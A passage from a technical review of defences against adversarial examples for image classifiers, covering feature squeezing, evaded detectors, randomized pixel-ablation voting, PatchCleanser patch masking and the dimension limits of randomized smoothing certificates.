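| Images | Method | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 bit per pixel | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Digits | 2 bits per pixel | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| Digits | 3 × 3 median | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 bits per colour | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 median | 0.214 | 0.205 |

The median filter, which had looked best on CIFAR-10, gave no protection and lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. Strong rounding, however, forced the attacker to make larger changes. Most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so the attacker has to move each one by nearly 0.5 before it rounds to a different value. A change of length 3.86 is enough to flip about 60 pixels this way. Rounding doesn't protect a pixel that starts near 0.5, because it turns a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 into a change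 from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues also defeated the combined detector, and found it not much stronger than rounding alone. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own digit network with a stricter alarm threshold, and it succeeded 68% of the time. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1%. But they applied the limit after the attack had minimised the ℓ2 distance, so an attack that searched within the limit might have succeeded more often. Randomising the rounding threshold cut the unlimited attack's success from 68% to 17%, but success rose to 47% once the attacker allowed for several thresholds. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, a 2018 follow-up, reported that stronger settings of existing attacks evaded the detector with little visible distortion.

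Other detectors did no better. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten, three of which used principal components, and evaded them all. Their attack used a single loss function for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. *RRISE* (2026) still describes defences without a proof of robustness as vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

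### Why the remaining directions are enough

The defender has to keep the directions the network needs for its task, and the network has to respond strongly to them. An attacker who knows which directions remain can search among them.

Even if compression leaves a linear score's margin intact, removing 10% of the gradient's squared length increases the distortion an attacker needs by only 5%. To double the required distortion, the defender has to remove three quarters of the squared length without lowering the margin.

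The experiments with smooth patterns suggest that it is hard to protect classifiers of photographs by reducing the dimensions an attacker controls. Guo and colleagues' attack still succeeded on every image when they restricted it to the smoothest 1.6% of the dimensions, so discarding the rest would not stop it. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attacks also got past the defence that won the 2017 competition.

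Compression can still be worthwhile when the input is redundant, as with images of digits that are almost black and white or images enlarged by copying pixels.

### Voting on random pixels

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a provable defence that removes dimensions at random. The classifier keeps m randomly chosen pixels, marks the rest as missing and labels what is left. It repeats this with thousands of random sets and outputs the most common label. An attacker can still alter k pixels, but most of the random sets contain none of them.

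For a digit with 784 pixels, of which each vote uses 45 and the attacker alters 8, the guarantee works as follows:

1. The chance that a random set misses all 8 altered pixels is (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777), or about 0.62.
2. A vote that misses them is the same before and after the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most the other 38% of votes.
3. If the leading label has more than 88% of the votes, it keeps more than half of them whatever the attacker does, so the output can't change.

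The proof makes no assumptions about the attack or the network. The classifier can't count the votes for every possible set, so it estimates the leading label's share of the votes from 10,000 random sets. Because this is an estimate, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

Even a unanimous vote protects against only a limited number of altered pixels, because the protection fails once the attacker can reach half the votes. This limit is roughly 0.69 × n/m, where n is the number of pixels. The table compares it with the number of altered pixels that Levine and Feizi could certify for the median test image, counting misclassified images as failures.

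| Images | Pixels kept | Limit | Median certified | Accuracy with defence | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 of 784 | 52 | 0 | 74.90% | 99.1% |
| Digits | 45 of 784 | 11 | 8 | 96.72% | 99.1% |
| Digits | 100 of 784 | 5 | 4 | 98.75% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 9 | 7 | 78.25% | 93.02% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 34 | 16 | 61.00% | 76.15% |

Keeping fewer pixels raises the limit but makes the votes less reliable. Accuracy falls by about 2.4 percentage points at the best setting for digits, and by about 15 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the median is low mainly because the network misclassifies many images. For the images it labels correctly, the median is 33, just below the limit of 34.

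A larger image helps this defender if the network can still recognise it from the same number of pixels, because the limit grows with n/m. The network also has to know which pixels are missing. A similar scheme by Lee and colleagues replaced the discarded values with random ones, and its median certificate on ImageNet covered changes to only one colour value.

A certificate is a lower limit on the number of pixels an attacker must change, and real attacks may need to change more. On digits, a black-box attack changed a median of 31 pixels before it defeated the 45-pixel classifier, compared with 9 for an unprotected network. A stronger attack might need fewer than 31, but not fewer than the certified number.

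### Covering a patch

If the altered pixels form a patch, the defender can cover all of them with one mask. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, which tries a set of masks chosen so that any patch up to a given size is covered by at least one of them. If the network gives the same label under every mask, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If not, it adds a second mask to the masked images that produced minority labels, and accepts a minority label only if the network still gives it under every second mask.

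The guarantee applies to images that the network labels correctly under every pair of masks. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one mask hides it, and the label under that mask stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. The defence rejects any wrong label in the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch.

According to the survey, PatchCleanser is accurate on 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and certifies 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Such a patch contains about 1,000 pixels, far more than the 16 scattered pixels that random voting certifies for the median photograph. An attacker who can alter scattered pixels has vastly more possible sets to choose from, and no small collection of masks could cover them all.

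Masking works only if the network can still classify masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each test image took 666 passes through the network, one for each of 36 masks and their 630 pairs. The results come from 2,000 images and a single training run per setting.

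These certificates normally cover a clean test image to which someone might add a patch. *MRCert* (2026) presents a masking defence that can also give a guarantee for an image that already contains a patch, as a deployed system would need. Other methods guarantee only that the system detects the patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the certified accuracy of one such detector fell significantly as patches grew.

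### The cost of dimension when every coordinate can change

If an attacker changes every pixel slightly, the defender has no clean pixels to vote on and no patch to cover. The usual certificate for this case comes from randomised smoothing, which adds noise to every input value, classifies many noisy copies and outputs the most common label. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the leading label gets a share p of the votes, no change with an ℓ2 length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the output. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, for example 2.33 when p is 0.99.

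If randomized smoothing uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 and the top class gets 99% of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.16 for any number of input dimensions n. But changing every coordinate by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 1.16/√n. That is 0.042 for an MNIST digit, 0.021 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which is less than one brightness step (1/255). Certifying the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on such a photograph with the same share of votes would take noise with a standard deviation of 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white.

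Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that provides ℓ∞ robustness for every underlying classifier must have a typical size at least on the order of ε√n in almost every pixel. For other ℓp budgets with p above 2, the required size grows as n^(1/2 − 1/p). *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) showed that normal noise has essentially the best dependence on n among noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels.

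The √n arises for the same reason that aligned changes have a larger effect than noise. Suppose the attacker raises every coordinate by ε and the classifier averages all n coordinates. The average shifts by the full ε, while independent noise of size σ in each coordinate shrinks to σ/√n. The noise therefore hides the shift only if σ is at least about ε√n. A guarantee for every classifier must hold for this one, so it requires noise at least that large.

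The certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger if the network tolerates the same amount of noise at every image size. If a larger image just repeats each pixel in a b by b block, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of b. The defender can then use b times as much noise with no loss of accuracy, and the radius stays the same. Real photographs contain some redundancy of this kind, but the proofs imply that if redundancy doesn't keep up with n, the noise needed to maintain the radius must eventually overwhelm the picture.

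Later work avoids the limit in theory. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) credits Li and colleagues (2022) with the first such method. They also measure the votes under a second noise distribution. This provides more information about the particular classifier, so the guarantee no longer has to cover every classifier with the same share of votes. The 2024 paper improves the constants in this result and reports up to 6.4% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet from a different noise distribution. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes partitioning the image to reduce the effect of dimension.

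The standard procedure also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE*, it classifies up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, which takes more than 1,500 GPU hours for the 50,000 validation images. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability.
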